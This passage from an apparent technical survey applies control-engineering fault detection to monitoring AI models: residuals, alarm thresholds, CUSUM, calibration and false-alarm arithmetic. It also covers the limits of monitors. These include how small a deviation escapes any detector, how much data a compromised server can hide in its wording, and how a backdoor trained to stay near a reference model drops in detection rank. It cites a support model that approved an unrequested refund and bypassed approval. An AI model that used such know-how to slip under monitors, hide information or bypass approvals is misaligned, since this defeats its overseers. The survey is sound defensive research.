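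The references can also fail. If the machine that runs the replays has a fault, both replays disagree with a healthy server, and the pattern again suggests an execution error. A second replay machine would give the operator three results to compare, enough to identify one faulty machine. But if both replay machines had the same compiler bug, they would agree with each other and the healthy server would look faulty. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), which borrows its theory from fault identification in multiprocessor computers, the number of failures that can be correctly identified depends on the system and its cross-checks. Better analysis of the same comparisons can't raise that limit, so the operator has to add a reference that fails in a different way.

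### One observer for each condition

An engineer can build a separate observer for each condition the plant might be in, including the faulty ones, instead of combining residuals from references for normal behavior. Varga calls this model detection. Each observer's residual stays near zero when the plant is in that observer's condition, so the engineer looks for the observer with a near-zero residual.

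Varga's example is the actuator that moves a control surface on an aircraft. A single number k determines how fast it follows a command. Suppose that the pilot commands a deflection of 10 degrees from rest:

| Condition | k | After 0.1 seconds | After 1 second | After 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Half efficiency | 7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Surface disconnected | 140 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
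| Stalled by its load | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

A bank of four observers can easily tell these conditions apart after a tenth of a second, but not after a minute, when all four predict the same position. The engineer would have to move the surface again to find out which condition it is in. Operators of AI models may likewise need to choose test prompts under which the possible conditions would lead to different behavior, since ordinary traffic might never reveal the difference.

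Engineers can learn observers from data when they don't know the equations. In *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on a process in its normal state and in each known faulty state. The observers for normal behavior run all the time, and once they detect a fault, a second group starts running to identify it. The thresholds vary with the state of the process, so the scheme can still identify a fault that differs slightly from the one it learned.

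### Safe and unsafe predictors for text

*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) built a bank of this kind for language models. It adapted a method that *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) had used to detect false statements. The method needs only the text, so it also works on models that customers can't inspect.

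An embedding model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The method extends this list with nonlinear combinations of its entries. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next token's vector from the current token's extended list, by minimizing the squared error over many examples. It fits four such matrices, one each for safe answers, unsafe answers, safe prompts and unsafe prompts.

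For a new conversation, the monitor adds up the squared prediction errors of the unsafe pair of matrices over all tokens and takes the square root. It does the same for the safe pair, then subtracts:

score = √(Σ unsafe errors²) − √(Σ safe errors²)

If the safe pair's errors at two tokens are 6 and 8, its total, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 10. If the unsafe pair's errors are 3 and 4, its total is 5, and the score is 5 − 10 = −5. A low score means that the unsafe pair predicted the text better, so the monitor flags the conversation. The subtraction works like y1 − y2, because text that is harder for both pairs to predict raises both totals.

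The researchers measured performance by F1, an average of precision and recall that is 100% for a perfect detector. They tested three embedding models on three sets of labeled conversations. The table shows the best result on each set. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the paper's figures for recall and accuracy.

| Dataset | Shortest answer included | Best F1 | Best F1 without the prompt | F1 from flagging everything | Safe conversations flagged |
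|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 150 tokens | 77.0% | 72.8% | 58% | 20% |
| Synthetic CoT Safety | 1 token | 83.7% | 83.0% | 47% | 9% |
| BeaverTails | 150 tokens | 86.7% | 85.6% | 80% | 35% |

The highest score is the least impressive, because about two thirds of the long BeaverTails answers are unsafe and a detector that flagged everything would already have an F1 of about 80%. Predictors given only the prompts reached 83.4%, so about half of the improvement over flagging everything comes from recognizing dangerous requests. That may be useful for filtering users' messages, but it isn't evidence that the monitored model has a fault.

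Classifiers trained for the task generally did better. The paper cites an F1 of up to 87.3% for one on BeaverTails. It gives a trained guard model's F1 on Aegis 2.0 as 80.8% in one place and 86.8% in another. Fitting the bank's four matrices takes much less computing than training a language model, but the bank still needs labeled examples of unsafe text, which anomaly detectors don't. The answers in these two datasets came from 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

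### How far the theory of paired predictors reaches

Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, work out when two such predictors can be told apart. They first show that two systems can produce nearly the same distribution of readings while behaving very differently over time.

A pair of one-number systems illustrates this:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + noise

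x(k+1) = −0.9 x(k) + noise

If the noise has a variance of 1, the readings of both systems have an average of 0 and a variance of about 5.3, so a detector that uses one reading at a time can't do better than chance. But one system drifts slowly, while the other tends to switch sign at every step. The predictor for the system that produced the readings has an average squared error of 1, and the predictor for the other system has about 18, so comparing their errors distinguishes the two systems within a few steps.

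Akrout and Wilson proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability of choosing the wrong system falls exponentially with the length of the text. The rate depends on how much the two predictors disagree in the contexts that occur in the text. No amount of text will separate the predictors if they are identical, or if they differ only in contexts that never occur in it, as with an untriggered backdoor.

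The proof assumes that the text follows one of two stable linear systems with normally distributed noise. On a set of false summaries, the average score, measured in standard deviations, grew roughly with the square root of length, as the theory predicts. The safety results fit the theory less well. On Aegis 2.0, the best setup was 80.3% accurate for answers of any length and 80.2% accurate for answers of at least 150 tokens. If the exponential rule held there, longer answers should have been much easier to classify. Real safe and unsafe answers probably vary too much for a single matrix to describe either group well.

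### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Most of the references described so far measure how unusual a model's behavior is, but the bank of safe and unsafe predictors is meant to measure whether it is harmful. Either property can occur without the other.

If a user asks for a pancake recipe in rhyming Latin, the answer will probably have high perplexity under a small model and produce activations unlike those on any trusted input, even though it is harmless.

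Akrout and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. A customer can't find a package that the tracking page lists as delivered, and asks a support model to check its transit history. The model replies that the system shows a successful delivery and that it has approved an immediate refund of $250. This is harmful because the customer didn't ask for a refund and the model bypassed the approval process. But the question and the reply are both ordinary customer service messages, so a reference model trained on many refund messages would probably not assign this one a low probability.

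The paper's method could miss this problem too. Its score combines the errors on the prompt with the errors on the answer, and each looks normal by itself. The method could detect the problem only if the embedding model reads the answer together with the prompt, so that the vectors for the word "refund" depend on what the customer asked.

A reference records what a model does or would do, but whether that behavior is harmful depends on what people want the model to do. To detect harm that is normal for a model, like constant flattery, the operator needs a standard that doesn't come from the model's behavior, such as SafetyDrift's written rules, the user's request, or labels from human reviewers.

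Anomaly detection can still help if harmful behavior is unusual more often than harmless behavior is. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, 5% of all answers are unusual, and half of the harmful answers are unusual. An unusual answer is then about 19 times as likely to be harmful as a usual one. But 99% of the unusual answers are harmless, and a monitor that flags only unusual answers misses half of the harmful ones.

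A bank of predictors avoids some of these false alarms, but it only works for kinds of harm that resemble its examples. If both pairs of matrices predict an answer badly, with total errors of 20 and 20, the score is zero, the same as for an ordinary answer with errors of 6 and 6. The Latin recipe could produce the larger errors, and so could a kind of attack that nobody had seen when the researchers collected their examples.

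Varga describes two ways to read a bank of observers, which give different results when the system is in a condition nobody modeled. If the monitor picks the observer with the smallest error, it always reports a known condition, even when none fits. If each observer has its own threshold, all of them can fire at once, which means the condition is not one of the modeled ones. Akrout and colleagues compare the two totals directly, so their monitor has to classify every answer as safe or unsafe. A separate threshold for each total would let it send unfamiliar answers to a reviewer.

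## Setting the alarm threshold

The operator of any monitor has to decide how large a residual justifies an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but flags more normal behavior. Engineers can derive the threshold from known limits on disturbances, let it vary with operating conditions, or take it from scores recorded during normal operation.

### The largest residual without a fault

*A Novel Observer-Centric Approach for Detecting Faults in Islanded AC Microgrids* (2022) sets the threshold at the largest residual that disturbances can cause when nothing is wrong:

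J_th = sup ‖r_w‖

Here r_w is the residual that a disturbance w causes, and "sup" means the largest value over all disturbances the engineer considers possible. If the limits on the disturbances are right, a larger residual must come from a fault, so there are no false alarms.

Suppose rain and evaporation add or remove at most 0.2 units per step in the leaking tank. With a gain of 0.4, a constant disturbance produces a residual of twice its size, so the threshold is 0.4. An unrecorded inflow of 0.3 would produce a residual of 0.6 in calm weather, but only 0.2 if evaporation removes 0.2. Detection is certain only if the fault is larger than 0.4, twice the limit on the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on a process's normal and faulty states. They derived the same factor of two, apart from a small safety margin, and also require the fault to last long enough. They couldn't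 calculate the limit on their networks' modeling error, so they propose using the largest error observed in training.

For language models, surprise has no comparable upper limit, and a model that is behaving normally will occasionally choose a word to which the reference model assigned almost no probability. A threshold set above every harmless residual would therefore be too high to catch anything.

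### Limits that widen with conditions

Modeling errors often grow with the signals. If the tank's true retention rate is somewhere between 0.89 and 0.91, the mismatch acts like an unrecorded inflow or loss of up to 1% of the level. At a gain of 0.4, this gives a residual of up to 0.2 when the level is 10 and up to 1.0 when it is 50. A fixed threshold would have to be 1.0, five times higher than needed when the level is 10. An adaptive threshold of 2% of the level works at both levels.

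One drawback is that an unrecorded inflow also raises the level, which raises the threshold. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* describes a design without this problem, in which the threshold falls as the residual grows.

The Binoculars ratio already works like an adaptive threshold. Flagging a text whose ratio exceeds 1.2 is the same as flagging surprise above 1.2 times the expected surprise, so the limit is higher for strange topics. An operator could also set separate thresholds for math and general questions, because a small reference model disagrees with a large one about three times as often on general questions as on math.

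### The chi-squared test

An engineer who knows how the noise is distributed can choose the false-alarm rate directly. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine the residuals of m sensors into one number:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual in normal operation, so z is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual from zero. If the noise is normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m. The engineer looks up the value that z exceeds with the desired probability and uses it as the threshold.

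For two sensors, the probability that z exceeds a value a is e^(−a/2), so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 9.21. In the earlier example of two correlated numbers, (1, −1) gives z = 20 and would raise an alarm, while (2, 2) gives 4.2 and wouldn't.

The lower the false-alarm rate, the more the threshold depends on the exact shape of the noise distribution. With normally distributed noise, a single residual is more than four standard deviations from zero about once in 16,000 readings. If the noise had the same standard deviation but exponential tails, this would happen about once in 290. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) shows how to recalculate the false-alarm rate for noise that isn't normally distributed, but the engineer still has to know the distribution. Nobody knows it for a language model's surprise or activations.

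### Thresholds from past scores

AI monitors therefore usually take their thresholds from a calibration set of data believed to be normal. The operator scores 1,000 normal runs, sorts the scores and places the threshold just below the tenth highest, so that about 1% of normal runs exceed it. This requires no equations and no assumption about the shape of the noise.

The size of the calibration set limits how low a false-alarm rate the operator can verify. Gao (2026) works out the minimum number of normal runs in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If the threshold is the highest of n independent scores, it is too low for a 5% limit only if all n scores fall below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 59 runs, this probability is just under 5%, so an operator with 59 independent normal runs can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. A limit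 of 1% takes 299 runs, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent.

A run can also give the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a normal run has a 5% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a run of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm and a run of twenty has a 64% chance. The remedy is to set the threshold using only the highest score from each calibration run.

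All of this assumes that later normal runs resemble the calibration runs. Gao tested this assumption on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%. The main monitors flagged 18.7 to 20% of the normal cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been only 0.2%.

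An acceptable average false alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one group. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only the text flagged 2.7% of normal cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging program Slack. Pooling scores from different groups can also cause missed faults. In one case, scores from older GPUs pushed the threshold too high to detect small faults on newer ones.

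### Adding up weak evidence

The chi-squared test judges each reading by itself, so it can miss a small fault that persists. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, as a way to detect such faults. The method dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

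S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + log(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest observation if there is a fault, and p₀ is its probability in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a healthy model chooses evenly between two phrasings and a faulty one chooses the first 60% of the time. The total rises by 0.18 each time the model picks the first phrasing and falls by 0.22 each time it picks the second, resetting to zero whenever it would go negative. The choices first, first, second, second, first, first give totals of 0.18, 0.36, 0.14, 0, 0.18 and 0.36. Without the reset, 10,000 healthy choices would bring the total down to about −200, and a fault that began then would need about another 10,000 choices to bring it back to zero.

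Let γ be the average number of tokens between false alarms that the operator will accept. Setting h to log γ is enough to meet this limit, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes. After a fault begins, the total rises on average by the KL divergence between faulty and normal behavior at each token, so:

delay ≈ log γ / KL

If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token and the operator accepts one false alarm per million tokens, the delay is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,400 tokens. That is longer than two average answers, so the monitor would have to carry its total over from one answer to the next. Accepting only one false alarm per billion tokens would lengthen the delay by half, to about 2,100 tokens. Halving the divergence would double the delay. A reference that separates faulty from normal behavior more clearly therefore helps more than a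 looser limit on false alarms.

CUSUM is optimal by the usual measure, which is the worst-case average delay for a given limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts how Gary Lorden proved this for very rare false alarms and George Moustakides later proved it for any limit. However, the proofs assume that the designer knows the distributions before and after the change, and the designer of an anomaly monitor has no after-change distribution, p₁, for a fault that nobody foresaw.

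Murguia and Ruths avoid this by adding z − b at each step instead of the log-likelihood ratio. The constant b has to be larger than m, the average of z in normal operation, or the total would climb to the threshold even without a fault. If b is too large, the detector will miss small faults.

The same approach works for surprise. In the earlier example of the three program repairs, swapping the first two probabilities raised a perfect reference's average surprise from 0.80 to 1.43. If a monitor subtracts 1.10 from the surprise of each choice and keeps a running total, the total falls by about 0.3 per choice in normal operation and rises by about 0.33 per choice after the swap. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per million choices, the monitor detects the swap after about 42 choices. A CUSUM designed for this exact fault would take about 22.

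CUSUM can't help when the fault is a single action, such as an agent sending one email to an attacker, because the action is over before any evidence can build up.

### How quickly real detectors react

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared this theory with detectors designed to identify when a language model starts making things up. The test used 2,700 answers in which people had marked the invented passages. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probability the writing model had given that token. Itkin estimated the divergence between true and invented passages at 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

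The real detectors were much slower. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens. A recurrent neural network, which learns how to score and accumulate the evidence, took 11 to 13 tokens on the passages it caught. But every detector missed more than two thirds of the passages. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens by a measure that also counts the misses, while invented passages averaged only 11 tokens.

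Most of the gap came from the network's score, which captured less than a quarter of the available divergence. Adjusting the threshold can't recover the rest. The divergence is also an estimate that assumes normally distributed measurements, the same assumption that made the simple CUSUM slow.

Even one false alarm per 100 tokens would be far too many for most uses. A typical answer in the test had about 120 tokens, so if false alarms are independent, about 70% of fully accurate answers would trigger at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of these answers would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 tokens.

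### When bad episodes are rare

Suppose a company runs 10 million agent episodes, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 17,000 hours to review them all.

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 95 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. A threshold that strict would also miss more bad episodes. The last two columns of the table show how many, assuming the scores of good and bad episodes are normally distributed with the same spread.

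| False-positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real, if detection stays at 95% | Detection rate with normal scores | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 81% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 60% | 6% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 38% | 28% |

This monitor would miss 62 of the 100 bad episodes at the strictest setting, even though its AUROC of 0.9975 is almost perfect.

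### Good rankings and noisy alarms

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Gao measured how well monitors with a high AUROC detect their targets under a fixed limit on false alarms. The first two monitors in the table combine activations with features of the text, and the others use activations alone.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected with a 5% limit | Detected with a 10% limit |
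|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether an agent will fail a browser task | 0.874 | – | – |

The third monitor missed all 38 cases at the 5% setting. Its AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection rates are for cases the agent attempted ten times, which gives a normal case up to ten chances to set off an alarm. For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent normal examples, too few to verify even a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and reporting its false-alarm rate as zero would have been misleading.

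In another test, Gao trained the refusal monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected more refusals and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so this kind of training isn't a reliable fix.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) found a similar gap with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image cut the model's success rate in simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the classifier separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. But when they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on runs with an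 uncovered camera, it issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on those same runs.

Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot also failed 43 of 100 runs with an uncovered camera. But the test was also easier than real use, because the training and test runs started from the same simulated scenes and the researchers counted warnings on the runs they had used to set the threshold. A threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores also allows several warnings in a long run.

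### Stopping rules with a guarantee

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the alarm threshold for whole runs. A second model, called a verifier, scores the text for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold λ. An alarm at any point in a safe run counts as a false alarm.

They offer two ways to choose λ. The first, conformal risk control, picks the highest λ for which

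(safe calibration runs flagged + 1) / (safe calibration runs + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 100 safe runs and a limit of 5%, λ may flag four of them. The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate will be at most ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With an unlucky set, it could be higher.

The second way guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the false-alarm rate for the operator's own calibration set is within the limit. This requires a more conservative threshold. Under Gao's version of the guarantee, λ could flag only one of the 100 runs.

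Both guarantees require labeled calibration runs that are exchangeable with later ones, meaning roughly that all the runs come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A new kind of user or a new model version can break this assumption. The guarantees also cover only the average over all safe runs, so one type of task could have far more false alarms than another.

Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead limit the share of unsafe runs that the monitor misses, but then it no longer controls false alarms. It also requires labeled examples of unsafe runs, which don't exist for a fault that nobody has seen.

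They tested the method on step-by-step solutions to math problems and on harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limits. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, gives approximate detection rates for conformal risk control with a 20% limit on false alarms:

| Test | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong math solutions by Mistral 7B | 80% |
| Wrong math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% |
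| Harmful answers, verifier trained for this dataset | 99.5% |
| Harmful conversations, general-purpose verifier | 32% |

The difference between the last two rows comes largely from the verifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the math verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which took no extra computation, detection at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. A limit of 20% is also 20,000 times the rate that the company with 10 million episodes would need.

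They compared their simple threshold with e-valuator, a method that tracks the likelihood ratio between wrong and correct solutions over the whole run. It raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/ε, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the ratio were exact, false alarms would stay within the limit however long the run lasted. But e-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data, and on Mistral's solutions one version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10%. The simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions, and earlier, but e-valuator caught 54% of the harmful conversations in the last row.

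### Bad data in the calibration set

The guarantees also assume that the runs labeled normal are normal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) measures what happens when that assumption fails. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. Each query looks ordinary, so the detector compares batches of 1,500 queries with a pool of past queries believed to be harmless. It converts the queries to vectors and measures the difference between each batch and the pool with the maximum mean discrepancy. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences between pairs of batches drawn from the pool.

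The researchers then mixed attackers' queries into the pool and recalculated the threshold. The table shows the share of new batches the detector flagged, averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic.

| Attackers' share of the pool | Harmless batches flagged | Batches with 5% attack queries flagged | Batches with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
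| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 1% contamination, detection of the weakest attacks fell by almost half. The false-alarm rate didn't change, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

With more contamination, the detector treats the mixture as normal. If 5% of the pool is attack queries, a batch with the same share almost never raises an alarm, while a harmless batch usually does. The detector measures only the size of the difference, and a clean batch differs from a contaminated pool as much as a contaminated batch differs from a clean pool. This is why the 62.7% in the third row is close to the 59.7% in the first. The detector still flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries.

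Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted data and controlling what enters the pool later, so that a slow attack is less likely to slip in.

A threshold for very rare alarms is even easier to contaminate. The company with 10 million episodes would need about 300,000 normal ones to verify a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. If it took them from its own logs without checking, about three would probably be bad. One of those three would then probably have the highest score, and the monitor would catch only episodes that scored even higher. The company could remove much of this risk by reviewing the few hundred highest-scoring episodes by hand before setting the threshold, if the reviewers can recognize the bad ones.

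### What an alarm should trigger

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Responding is worthwhile if the harm prevented when an alarm is real, multiplied by the share of alarms that are real, exceeds its cost. Suppose that each bad episode causes $10,000 of harm, the response always prevents it, and the monitor catches 95 of the 100 bad episodes. The costs below are invented.

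| Response | Cost per alarm | Share of alarms that must be real | Highest worthwhile false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the episode | $0.05 | 1 in 200,000 | Any |
| A person reads the log | $5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.9% |
| The monitor stops the task | $50 | 1 in 200 | 0.19% |
| The company suspends the service | $5,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.001% |

One episode in 100,000 is bad, which is often enough that the cheapest check would be worth running on every episode. Suspending the service is worthwhile only once half the alarms are real, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. The same residual can therefore have several thresholds, each with its own response.

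Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could halt the text, call a stronger verifier or alert a person. The verifier could also filter alarms before they reach a person. If this second check also catches 95% of bad episodes and wrongly passes on 1% of normal ones, the company's 100,000 alarms shrink to about 1,090, of which 90 are real. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If strange but harmless requests tend to trigger both, and the second check passes on 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, people would have to read about 10,000 logs.

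The response to an alarm also has to come in time. If an agent is about to send a payment, the operator can hold the payment until the second check finishes. A wrong answer to a question may still be correctable minutes later. An operator could therefore flag actions that can't be undone, such as deleting files, on weaker evidence than harmless actions such as reading them.

Stopping isn't always safe. Mahato and Ren tried replacing a robot's commands with a dummy action while a warning was active, and tried aborting the task. They point out that neither response diagnoses what went wrong or completes the task, and that a real system would need a tested fallback. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished.

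## What happens when the monitored model adapts

Classical fault detection assumes that a fault doesn't depend on the observer's gain or the alarm threshold. An actuator, for example, wears out the same way whether or not anyone monitors it. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2016) points out that engineers usually designed classical fault detection methods for benign failures.

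A language model can adapt to its monitor. Training may reward it for keeping residuals small, whether or not the developer intends this, and a capable model may also reason about being monitored while it works. The closest case control engineers have studied is an attacker who knows the plant's equations and noise levels and wants to avoid detection. Their results establish limits on both what a monitor can detect and what the attacker can do without being detected.

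### A limit that holds for every detector

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, consider an attacker who can replace the commands sent to a linear plant. A detector reads the plant's outputs for k steps and decides whether an attack is under way. Suppose it must always catch an attack with at least some fixed probability, such as 90%. They call the attack ε-stealthy if no such detector can make its false-alarm probability fall faster than about

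e^(−εk)

as k grows. They proved that an attack is ε-stealthy if the KL divergence between the attacked and the normal outputs averages at most ε nats per step in the long run. (The proof also requires the attacked outputs to be ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match averages over many runs.)

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per step, the best detector's false-alarm probability can fall to roughly 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 steps. At 0.0001 nats, reaching the same probability takes 100,000 steps. A more accurate reference model or a secret threshold can't beat this limit, because the limit applies even to a detector that knows exactly how the attack changes the outputs.

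The exponential rule describes very long runs. For a text of fixed length, Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler limit:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

D is the total divergence over the whole text. If an adapted model deviates by 0.0001 nats per token, 500 tokens give D = 0.05, and the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is at most √0.025, or 0.16. A detector that flagged texts at random would have a difference of zero. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 17% of the deviating texts. The inequality holds for any two probability distributions, so applying it to language models doesn't require assuming linearity or normal noise.

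More text makes detection easier if the deviation continues. The limit rises to 0.5 at 5,000 tokens and to 1 at 20,000, where it no longer restricts detection. But CUSUM would need about 138,000 tokens to detect this deviation if the operator accepted one false alarm per million tokens.

Reading more kinds of output can also help. D covers only what the monitor reads, and a change that barely affects the text may cause a much larger divergence in the activations or tool calls.

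### What staying hidden costs the attacker

The same mathematics limits the attacker. Bai and colleagues measure damage by how much the attack increases the squared error of the observer's predictions. For a plant with one output, they proved that an ε-stealthy attack can add at most d − 1 times the residual's normal variance, where d is the larger solution of

d − 1 − log d = 2ε

| Divergence per step, in nats | Largest added error, as a share of the residual's normal variance |
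|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 350% |

An attacker who causes no divergence can do no damage. When the divergence limit ε is small, the possible damage grows with the square root of ε, so a limit 100 times tighter reduces the possible damage only about tenfold.

The guarantee depends on measuring damage by the same outputs the monitor reads. Bai and colleagues also exclude plants in which an attacker can change the state without changing any output. Weerakkody and colleagues give a rank test for such plants, similar to the one for undetectable faults. For an AI model, the corresponding case is harm that doesn't show in anything the monitor records.

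### A cap on hidden information

Rinberg and colleagues derive a similar limit for their replay check, which looks for data that a compromised server hides in the wording of a model's answers. The verifier knows the random seed, so it can predict an honest server's tokens almost perfectly on average. It can therefore set a low threshold for surprise, r bits per token.

The limit follows from counting the texts that could pass. If the threshold is r bits per token, a text of n tokens passes only if its total surprise is at most rn bits, so its probability is at least 2^(−rn). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(rn) texts can pass. Choosing one of them conveys at most rn bits, whatever code the model uses. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer can hide at most 50 bits.

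The theorem relies on several conditions:

- the attacker can't send data out any other way, such as through the timing of responses
- the verification server is honest
- a tamper-evident log records every input, output and seed
- the attacker can't predict or influence which answers the verifier will check
- every outgoing message belongs to a logged request

The formula's limit on false alarms is not useful, because it falls below 1 only if r is larger than the most information a single token can carry, about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measured false alarms and leakage together on 500 ordinary prompts. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept and took the logarithm of the count.

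For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If stealing a one-terabyte model took a day without the verifier, it would take more than 200 days with it. The 0.5% figure is cautious in assuming that the attacker exploits every acceptable token perfectly, but it could be too low if an attacker found prompts for which the verifier accepts more tokens than usual.

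The cap applies only if the server has been tampered with, because a replay reproduces whatever the model's own weights write. The counting argument would also work with a trusted small model as the reference, regardless of where the text came from, but the small model can't use a seed to account for the text's ordinary randomness. In the earlier example of three program repairs, the small model's normal surprise was 0.99 nats, or 1.4 bits, per choice. With a threshold at that level, 500 such choices could hide about 700 bits.

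### Why the cap doesn't stop a single harmful act

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take 80 trillion tokens to send at 0.1 bits per token, so the cap works well against the theft of a whole model. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 2,560 tokens, or about five answers of 500 tokens, and revealing whether a program contains a particular security hole takes a single bit, or about 10 tokens.

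A limit on average divergence has the same weakness. Suppose that a normal agent makes a certain harmful payment in a fraction q of its episodes and an adapted agent makes it in a fraction p. If nothing else changes, the divergence per episode is:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Let q be one in a million, and let the divergence be 0.05 nats per episode, as in the 500-token example. Then p can be as high as 0.0064, or about one episode in 160. A company with 10 million episodes could have up to about 64,000 harmful payments instead of 10.

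A monitor that checked each payment before it went through could still catch payments to an attacker, because an action to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats. This works only if the reference model can distinguish the attacker's account from an ordinary supplier's. Preventing a single act therefore requires checking that act, for example with a rule about who may receive money.

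### A backdoor trained to stay close to the reference

Activation-matched finetuning, which fits a public model to the monitored model's activations, has been tested once against an adapted model. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing internally from the public model. They assumed the attacker knew the detection method but not the prompts or random seed used to fit the reference model.

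| Penalty | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor fired | z-score of the Harry Potter group | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Mild | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Medium | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Strong | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

The table shows results for the set of prompts on which the penalty concealed the backdoor better. On the other set tested, the backdoor fired 35 to 44% of the time and the z-score stayed between 2.4 and 3.1.

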